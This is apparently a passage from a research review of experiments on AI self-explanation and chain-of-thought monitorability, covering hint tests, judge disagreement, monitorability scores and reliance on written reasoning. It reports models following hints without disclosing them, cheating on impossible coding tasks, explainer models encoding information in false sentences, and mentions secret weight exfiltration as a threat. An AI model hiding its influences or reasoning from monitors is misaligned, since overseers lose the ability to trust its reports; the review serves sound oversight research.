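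Training on these questions made models much better at answering them, including on new kinds of prompt. But Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour as well as Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own, and vice versa. Binder and colleagues had seen something similar when they asked whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5%. Models may have special access to the word they are about to write but not to why something in the prompt influenced them, which is what overseers usually want to know.

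A model's explanation can be useful even if the model has no special access to its own workings, but it is no better than a well-informed outsider's guess. This is a bigger problem on tasks that outsiders can't follow. How researchers train models to explain themselves also matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations as well as yes-or-no predictions. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. The paper also cites a training method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on questions where researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

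### Noticing planted concepts

Another way to test self-knowledge is to change a model's internal state and see whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) recorded Claude's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the result to Claude's activations in a new conversation. In that conversation, Claude was told that researchers might inject a thought and was asked whether it detected one.

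Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. It did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested real awareness of the concept.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to explaining an answer. Lindsey forced the model to respond with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread beforehand, the model said it had meant the word. This claim depended on a real internal state, but the model invented the reason it gave for saying the word.

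Naming a concept is probably harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. When the models guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things. Models may also be able to detect more than they do by default, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* improved detection by about 75% by adding a trained vector to the activations. However, these experiments varied the planted concept and how the researchers planted it, not the difficulty of a task the model was working on.

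### Tools that put activations into words

Instead of relying on what a model volunteers, researchers can train a language model to describe activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, inserted features from Llama-3.1-8B into an explainer model as if they were words, and trained it to describe the text that activates them. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature would be active, as a correlation multiplied by 100. Training used only sparse autoencoder features, so the last two columns test the explainers on unfamiliar kinds of activation:

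| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45 | 49 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 21 | 12 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 34 | 39 | 19 |

The explainers performed almost equally well on new features, but the two models less similar to the one under study did much worse on unfamiliar activations. An overseer who tested them only on features would have missed this. Llama-3-8B did as well as the model under study, which suggests that having similar internal representations matters more than being the same model. The descriptions may also repeat errors in the automated labels that Li and colleagues used for training.

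*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no correct labels. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

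But a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation doesn't have to be true. Training normally starts from Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these with implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its two models had apparently learned to use false sentences as a code. So good reconstruction isn't enough to show that a description is right, whether the input is easy or hard.

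Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help in practice. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked it whether an edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. It could also consult a natural language autoencoder, sparse autoencoder features or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

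The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in quirk is easier to find because it shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. They had filtered out unstable behaviour and edits that changed several things at once, so the tools failed on relatively clean cases. They see this failure as a bad sign for questions that nobody can check by editing the prompt, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. The experiment covered only tools that read activations, so tools that trace circuits might do better.

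These results are averages over all the test cases, with no separate scores for easy and hard tasks. Addition would be a good first task for comparing the two, because researchers already know much of the mechanism and can make the sums longer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model label groups of features on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers. The labels were mostly phrases such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens", and almost none named a step in the arithmetic, yet they scored well on the standard measures of label quality. A test with longer sums would therefore have to check whether the descriptions mention the intermediate results, because descriptions that omit them could still score well on the standard measures.

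## Do models disclose fewer influences on hard questions?

A chain of thought comes before the answer, unlike the self-explanations in the last section, so a model that is about to follow a user's suggestion or a leaked answer key can mention it while reasoning. Few experiments compare easy and hard questions, and most of those report less disclosure on the hard ones. But the usual tests could give lower scores on hard questions even if models were equally open about their influences, and nobody seems to have ruled this out.

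### The hint test

Suppose a model answers B to a question with four options, then switches to C when researchers add the line "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (C)". The disclosure rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Other hints put the answer in the question's metadata or in a line of grading code, or present it as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

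Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some switches would have happened without the hint. In those cases there is nothing to disclose, and an accurate chain of thought counts as a failure. The usual correction looks at switches to options that the hint did not mention. A model that abandons B at random should land on A, C and D equally often, so half the number of switches to A and D is an estimate of the chance switches to C. With $n$ options, $s$ switches to the hinted option, $o$ switches to other options and $d$ switches with disclosure, the corrected rate is

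$$\frac{d}{s - o/(n-2)}$$

Here is an invented example in which a model discloses exactly half of the hints that influence it:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted option | 200 | 200 |
| Switches to the other two options | 20 | 200 |
| Estimated chance switches to the hinted option | 10 | 100 |
| Switches with disclosure | 95 | 50 |
| Raw disclosure rate | 47.5% | 25% |
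| Corrected disclosure rate | 50% | 50% |

Without the correction, disclosure would appear to fall by nearly half on the hard questions.

The correction is also less reliable on hard questions, because chance switches don't spread evenly over the options. In a 2026 replication of the hint test on thirty models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of the questions it had missed right on another try with no hint, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. If the hint points to the right answer, the correction misses many of these switches and disclosure looks too low. If the hint points to a different wrong answer, the switches inflate the estimate of chance and disclosure looks too high.

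### GPQA and MMLU

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that models disclosed influences less often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the generally easier MMLU. Later work has confirmed only part of this pattern.

In the thirty-model replication, almost every model followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on MMLU, plausibly because models are less confident in their own answers on harder questions. But the replication averages disclosure rates over the two datasets, so it doesn't show whether models mentioned the hints less often on GPQA.

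*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on 300 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The paper says it will report disclosure rates separately for MMLU and GPQA, but it gives separate figures only for accuracy. The classifications are public, so someone could compare the two rates.

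In the published figures, the twelve models' accuracy without hints ranged from 67.7% to 90.9% on the same questions, so the questions were harder for some models than for others. The more accurate models tended to disclose more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The pessimistic claim would predict this, but the models also differ in how they were trained. Young also ran each question only once without a hint and did not correct for answers that changed by chance, which probably happens more often in weaker models.

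Even a clear gap between GPQA and MMLU would be hard to interpret, because the datasets differ in more than difficulty. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) found that models often resisted hints on algebra word problems but followed them much more on commonsense questions. The paper suggests that hints have more influence on open-ended questions, which are not necessarily hard.

### Right and wrong hints

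The thirty-model replication also contains some indirect evidence that models disclose less on hard questions. A hint that points to the right answer can only change a wrong answer, so the model had already failed every question where such a hint changed its answer. The model could answer most of the questions with wrong hints. All thirty models disclosed right hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

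Some of this gap came from models solving the question on the second try. The replication reran each failed question five times without a hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model got right at least once. The median gap fell to 19 points. The gap was 21 points in a separate check that counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the answer seemed to depend on it.

Difficulty could explain what remains, but so could the hint being right. A model that is pointed to the right answer can often find a good argument for it and may then have no reason to cite the hint. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model was asked whether someone could transport a coin along a sea of mercury. At first it reasoned that the coin would sink, and answered no. After a hint from a professor, it reasoned that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and answered yes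 without mentioning the professor. According to the paper, such reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the new argument could still have produced the new answer. Either way, an overseer could not learn about the professor's hint from the reasoning.

### Disagreement between judges

In these studies, another language model usually judges whether a chain of thought discloses a hint. Young judged the same 10,276 cases in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% as disclosing the hint. A pipeline that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models classified 82.6% as disclosing it.

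The gap was largest for hints from a professor, at 53.9% against 97.3%. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), counts 883 professor hints that only the pipeline accepted and 2 that only Sonnet accepted. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether a hint mentioned in the reasoning was "load-bearing", meaning the answer depended on it. The keyword search accepted any mention.

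The choice of judge also changed the order of the models. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranked third under Sonnet and ninth under the pipeline, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under Sonnet and first under the pipeline. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The choice of judge may also explain some of the disagreement about DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues reported that it disclosed 39% of hints, whereas Young found 74.8%, using more explicit hints and possibly an updated version of the model. The thirty-model replication found much more disclosure than the original study when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, but a figure close to the original when Claude 3 Opus judged the same ones. However, R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and a different judge can't explain that.

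One of R1's transcripts shows why judges disagree. The question was about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin, and a leaked line of grading code gave B as the answer. R1 argued at length for C but noted several times that the code accepted B. It ended its reasoning with C, then answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because R1 had referred to the code and then switched. Claude 3 Opus did not, because the written argument was for C.

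Judges may make more mistakes on hard questions, where the reasoning tends to be longer. Young's panel read at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, and Sonnet read at most 8,000. The median chain of thought ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, or very roughly 3,000 to 15,000 characters. If the only mention of a hint was in text that Sonnet never received, the case would count as undisclosed. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) rescores most of its results with two other judge models and two differently structured prompts. This check would reveal errors specific to one judge, but not errors that all the judges share.

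Which text the overseer reads matters even more. In a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Many of the newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so their disclosure rates depend partly on what the summary leaves out.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

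Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, treat disclosure as a prediction problem. A monitor reads what a model wrote and tries to predict a stated property of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, counts 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect. They include the hint test and more natural versions, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
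- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known routes to the solution. In one, a muon travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and the model has to find its speed. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor looks for one of the routes, such as the Lorentz factor.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result reveals the behaviour. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor looks for evidence of that.

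The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that never flags gets zero.

Hints need a further step, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Guan and colleagues therefore sample each question many times with and without the hint. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be how often the model picks the hinted option in each case. The share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is at least

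$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

The monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least this share, and proportionally less if it flags fewer.

In one of their examples, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so $p_0 = 0.25$. When given the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so $p_1 = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$. The minimum share of hinted answers caused by the hint is 0.60/0.85, or 71%, but the actual share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%.

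This raises the score on questions where the model is guessing. Suppose the model's reasoning discloses 60% of the hints that influence it, and the monitor catches every disclosure. In the example above, the monitor would flag 56% of the hinted answers, for a detection score of 0.56/0.71 = 0.80. On an easy question where the model never picks the hinted option unaided, the same rate of disclosure would give a score of 0.60. Other things equal, hard questions should therefore score higher.

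The score still depends on the monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports an average score of 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor and 0.04 with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, on the same models and tasks. Guan and colleagues accept this dependence, since under their definition reasoning in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that cannot read French. So a lower score on hard questions could come from a monitor that cannot follow them.

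The score also covers only questions on which the hint has a measurable effect, and these can be a small minority. Other researchers later ran the hint tests on three DeepSeek models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 19% to 24% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, qualified, but only 3% to 5% of problems from the easier MATH dataset did. Comparing average scores on the two datasets would therefore compare about a fifth of the hard problems with a few unusual easy ones.

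### Longer reasoning

Guan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not seem to reduce monitorability much overall in two of OpenAI's large training runs. An exception was the GPQA hint test, where monitorability fell during o3's training, probably because the model came to write less reasoning on those questions.

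OpenAI concludes from this that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model used the hint, also helped, mainly through the model's new reasoning and less through its reply to the user.

These results don't show that hard questions are easier to monitor. Models usually write more on harder problems, but Guan and colleagues varied how much a model reasoned on the same set of tests. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought were longer when the model hid a hint than when it disclosed it. Both findings could be true if more reasoning on any one question increases disclosure, but models disclose least on the questions that need the most reasoning.

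Across models, Young found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and disclosure. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest reasoning and the second-highest disclosure rate, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest reasoning and ranked tenth for disclosure. The title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) indicates that training a model to reason more briefly need not make its reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

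### Larger puzzles

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that disclosure falls with difficulty. It uses OpenAI's score to measure disclosure on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, with 200 puzzles in each of three size groups. Scores fell as the puzzles grew. They were also lower on GPQA than on MMLU's college science questions, a comparison that at least stays within science.

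Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model can work out the answer to an easy puzzle in its reasoning, but may fall back on the hint without saying so when a puzzle is beyond its ability. This explanation is plausible, and using puzzles avoids the problem of comparing different subjects. But the two models had only 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the way the study selected questions could also have lowered the scores on hard puzzles.

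The study included only questions where the model gave the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it, based on only a few answers per question. Suppose a model finds a question so hard that it ignores the hint and guesses among four options. With four answers in each condition, the hint would still appear to have an effect about a third of the time. The model would correctly leave the hint out of its reasoning, but the question would score zero. This rarely happens on easy questions, because the model rarely picks the hinted wrong answer by chance. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reduces the problem by using 60% of the samples to choose questions and the rest to score them.

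This bias works in the opposite direction to the score's inflation on guessed questions, and it is unclear which effect is larger. The monitor may also have been less accurate on the longer reasoning about larger puzzles. Xiong and colleagues checked their main monitor against a second one, and the two monitors' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.98 on five tests. But they compared scores within each test, so the check would not reveal a weakness that both monitors shared on harder tests.

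### Training on hard problems

Xiong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the mathematics problems they used for training. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on easy problems (those solved in at least 8 of 16 attempts), hard ones (solved in 1 to 8) or a mixture, then measured its monitorability on the same tests:

| Training problems | Average score | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Science tests | General tests |
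|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Their explanation is that a model rarely solves hard problems, so it gets few rewards and doesn't settle into consistent ways of reasoning. The model trained on hard problems was also considerably less capable than the others. If this is right, models lose monitorability when they train on problems that are too hard for them, and a stronger model might learn from the same problems without losing it.

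Raising the limit on training responses from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens had a smaller effect in the same direction, lowering the average from 0.36 to 0.29. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, which was about how long a finished model reasons, but it means the same can't safely be assumed for training.

### What would explain lower scores?

Weaker attachment to an answer, chance switches and mistakes by the judge could each lower the scores on hard questions without any change in how open models are. They call for different checks:

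| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model is less attached to its own answer | Compare easy and hard questions on which the hint shifts answers by the same amount |
| More switches happen by chance | Sample each question many times without the hint, and use separate samples to select and score questions |
| The judge misses more disclosures | Give several judges the full reasoning and check them against people on hard questions |
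| The model really discloses less | See whether the gap remains after the other checks |

Weaker attachment to an initial answer should not by itself change the disclosure rate, since it affects how often models follow hints, not whether they mention them. But it could change which hints count toward that rate. A hint that overturns a confident answer probably has to appear in the reasoning, while one that decides between nearly equal answers may go unmentioned. Some evidence links uncertainty to worse explanations. Xiong and colleagues found that versions of a model with less random output usually had higher monitorability scores. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures whether an answer depends on the reasoning steps that are supposed to support it, found that less faithful answers tended to come with greater uncertainty.

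Evidence from outside the hint test makes a real decline in disclosure more likely, because chance switches cannot affect it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) labels chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful and reports that unfaithful ones become more common as problems get harder or less like familiar data. Its counts imply that 52% of chains of thought with wrong answers were unfaithful, against 23% of those with right answers. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so this difference alone could produce much of the trend. The benchmark also measures something broader than disclosure, and its labels depend on someone's judgement of the text.

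All of these hints give away the answer, so the model can use them without working anything out. Results may differ for hints that the model has to decode. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that models given such hints tended to write out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports undisclosed influences even in reasoning that the model needed.

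## Does a model depend more on its written reasoning when the task is harder?

The hint tests measured whether the written reasoning disclosed the hint, but not whether the model relied on that reasoning, meaning that its answer would change if the reasoning did. Models generally rely more on written reasoning when they need it to reach an answer, and hints that take some working out usually appear in the text. But recent experiments also found that something can influence an answer through reasoning the model needs without being mentioned there.

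### The argument from necessity

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can't move from a higher layer back to a lower one. As Korbak and colleagues point out, it can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. The chain of thought therefore works as a kind of memory for intermediate results.

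Suppose a model has 100 layers, and a calculation has 250 steps that each need the previous result and take up at least one layer. The model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write a token, so it needs at least two tokens between the question and the answer. Real models manage far fewer steps per token, but the example shows how little text the architecture strictly requires. That text doesn't have to be readable either, since the two tokens could be in a private code.

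Korbak and colleagues argue separately that models' written reasoning is usually readable because models learn from human writing and so tend to use written reasoning as people do. They also argue that many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, probably require long planning. If so, the model would have to write out its plans in text that people can usually understand.

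They distinguish this necessity from *propensity*, a model's habit of writing out reasoning that it could have done silently. A habit could disappear if training rewards shorter reasoning or if the model learns that someone is reading. Necessity is more durable because it lasts as long as the model can't do the task silently. It is unclear how much each has contributed when monitors have caught misbehaviour in written reasoning.

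Reliance experiments test one part of this argument, whether the answer depends on the model's written reasoning, but they can't show whether that reasoning includes what an overseer is looking for.

### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

The basic methods come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions. The model got 96% of the science questions right with or without reasoning.

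They also varied difficulty directly, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. At any model size, written reasoning changed the answer less often on the easier sums. Larger models also relied on it less, presumably because they could do more of the addition without writing it out.

One of their results shows that a model can rely on its written reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet these questions ranked second of eight tasks for reliance. The reasoning often changed the model's answer without improving it.

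### Wrong steps on easy and hard tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a much larger version of the inserted-mistake test. For questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning, they corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

Suppose the question is how many pens Ana has left if she buys 3 boxes of 4 and gives away 2. The model's first step is 3 × 4 = 12, and the researchers change it to 3 × 7 = 21. The model may then carry the mistake through and answer 19, or it may recover and answer 10, either by pointing out the error or by continuing as if it weren't there.

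The table gives the share of wrong steps that models carried through to a wrong answer, with their normal accuracy on each dataset in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

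For Gemma and Llama, the mistakes affected the model's answers more on datasets where the model was less accurate. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences. Llama was about as accurate on GSM8K as Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard, yet it carried less than a third as many mistakes through to its answers.

The first round of experiments also confounded difficulty with the type of mistake. GSM8K problems got wrong numbers or wrong operations, while the other datasets got misleading statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore ran the two missing combinations, using the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task. These are Gemma's results:

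| Type of mistake | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of mistake did more damage on the harder task, so the type of mistake can't explain the whole pattern. Changing the size of the numerical mistakes shifted the rates by no more than 4 percentage points within a task. Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of mistake.

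The 98.8% figure is too high because the statistical model represents difficulty by ranking the datasets, so its estimate also includes the effects of other differences between them, such as subject and answer format. On multi-step arithmetic, the type of mistake made a difference of 46 points, compared with the 12 points that difficulty added for misleading statements. A wrong number directly corrupts an arithmetic problem, but the language model may be able to ignore a misleading statement.

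Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because all the questions have four options and the researchers used the same kinds of mistake throughout. Across 29 subjects, the share of mistakes carried through ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and it was generally higher in the subjects Gemma found harder.

Some of the automatic labels are also wrong. Two people read a random sample of continuations and judged that Gemma had carried the mistake through in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the benchmarks rank in the same order but the differences between them are smaller.

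### What following a wrong step measures

A model that carries a mistake through has relied on the text, but it has also failed to notice the mistake. Mistakes are easier to notice on easy problems. The question about Ana's pens is still in the prompt, so a model can reread it, silently redo the multiplication and continue. That would count as recovery even if the model needed its written steps to reach the answer.

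Jia and Mu's labels can't establish whether a model ignored its written reasoning. When they changed the instructions to the language model that classified the recoveries, the share of continuations labelled as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%. Their data are therefore too weak to support calling reasoning on easy tasks "decorative".

Another experiment on the same Llama model and dataset suggests greater dependence on the written reasoning. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted a step in GSM8K solutions and deleted the later steps, then immediately measured the model's confidence instead of letting it continue. Llama lost more than 96% of the margin by which it had favoured the right answer. In Jia and Mu's experiment, where Llama could continue, it carried through only 12.4% of mistakes.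 The model seems to depend on its written steps but can often repair mistakes in them if allowed to continue. Ye and colleagues' figure also includes the effect of losing the later steps, so it probably overstates the effect of the mistake itself.

Models also differed in how much they relied on their written reasoning for the same problems. On a set of logic puzzles, corrupting Llama's reasoning reduced its margin by 84%. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, and corrupting its reasoning increased its confidence in the right answer.

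In both experiments, later steps mattered less. In Jia and Mu's, Gemma carried through 33.5% of mistakes placed a quarter of the way into the reasoning and 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way in. Ye and colleagues found that steps after about the 70% to 85% point contributed little or nothing. An overseer who skips to the end of a long chain of thought may therefore be reading the part that affected the answer least.

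The DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's table appears to hardly rely on its reasoning. But *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model differently, by comparing answers before and after reasoning. Models trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, including this one, changed their answers in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

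The conflict probably comes from where Jia and Mu put the mistakes. This model first thinks at length in a marked-off block and then writes up a solution, and they corrupted the write-up. If the original thinking was still in its context, the model could have gone back to that.

### A task that models cannot do silently

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided many of these problems with a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through a list of swaps, writing out the contents after each one. If the first instruction swaps boxes 1 and 2 and the second swaps boxes 2 and 3, the correct sequence is BACD, then BCAD. If Xin changes the model's first written line to CABD, a model that follows the edit ends with CBAD, while one that corrects it ends with BCAD.

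Without written steps, no capable model in the experiment did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. These models had up to 14 billion parameters and dozens of layers, which shows that real models fall far short of one useful step per layer.

With written steps, the smallest Qwen3 models followed the edits 16% to 18% of the time and the largest 97% to 100%. No model repaired more than 6% of the edits. Part of the increase with model size is trivial, because a model that can't track the letters can't follow an edit. But even on problems where the model's own steps had been correct before the edit, the rate of following edits rose from about 40% for the smallest Qwen3 models to nearly 100% for the largest.

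Xin's results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Xin found that larger and more accurate models relied more on their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.99 between following the edits and getting the steps right. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning, and Jia and Mu found that models relied on it more where accuracy was lower.

The difference probably comes from what the models could do without writing. A larger model can answer more school science questions without writing anything, so its written reasoning on them matters less. None of Xin's models could track four swaps without writing, so a better model still relied on its written steps and was better at carrying each line forward. If this is right, reliance depends less on a model's error rate than on whether it can reach the answer without writing. Models often make more errors on tasks that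 require written reasoning, but a model can need written reasoning for a task and still almost always get it right.

Xin's task is artificial, and its worked examples showed models how to build each line from the one before. Evidence from larger models and ordinary questions is less exact but fits the same account. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to read the eventual answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU but only up to 30% on the harder GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. More of the written reasoning therefore seems to have been necessary on the harder questions.

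### Facts that are harder to recall

Questions can also be hard because the model doesn't know the relevant facts. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied this kind of difficulty by asking four models the same MMLU questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less text online for models to learn from. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite, such as "from" with "to", and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed.

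On questions that mainly test knowledge of medicine, world religions and global facts, the mistake lowered this probability by more than about 1% of its value for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Most of these answers may not have changed, but those that did show a similar pattern. Among knowledge questions that models answered in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times.

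On mathematics and formal logic, models' average reliance on their written reasoning hardly varied with the language. Resck and colleagues attribute this to models having to work out these answers in any language, whereas they can recall a medical fact in English but may not be able to in Yoruba. When working in languages with less text, models relied on their reasoning for more answers, but not more heavily for each one.

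Low confidence did not identify which answers depended on the reasoning. On knowledge questions, reliance on the reasoning was higher in languages with lower average confidence, an almost perfect correlation across the eight languages (−0.97). Within a language, however, less confident answers relied on the reasoning no more than confident ones did (−0.01). This is a form of *Simpson's paradox*, because the trend between groups disappears within them.

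This may be partly because the researchers measured confidence after the model had finished reasoning, when it typically gave its answer a probability close to 1. A model that could have answered without reasoning would then look as confident as one that needed to work the answer out. Measuring confidence before any reasoning might better distinguish the two cases.

The Yoruba results are also less reliable than the English ones. Models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. The model that inserted the mistakes also often changed more than one word. When Resck and colleagues counted only correct answers, the trend on knowledge questions halved and was no longer statistically significant. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may answer more questions correctly in Yoruba.

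### Hints that need computation

If models reveal what influences their answers when they need to reason in writing, they should reveal a hint more often when they have to work it out than when they can simply copy it. Scott Emmons and co-authors first tested this in 2025, using only Gemini models. In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families.

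A simple hint names a wrong option directly. A computed hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

Every model chose the hinted option more often with a simple hint than without one, even counting only the answers that didn't mention the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With computed hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used such a hint generally wrote out how they decoded it.

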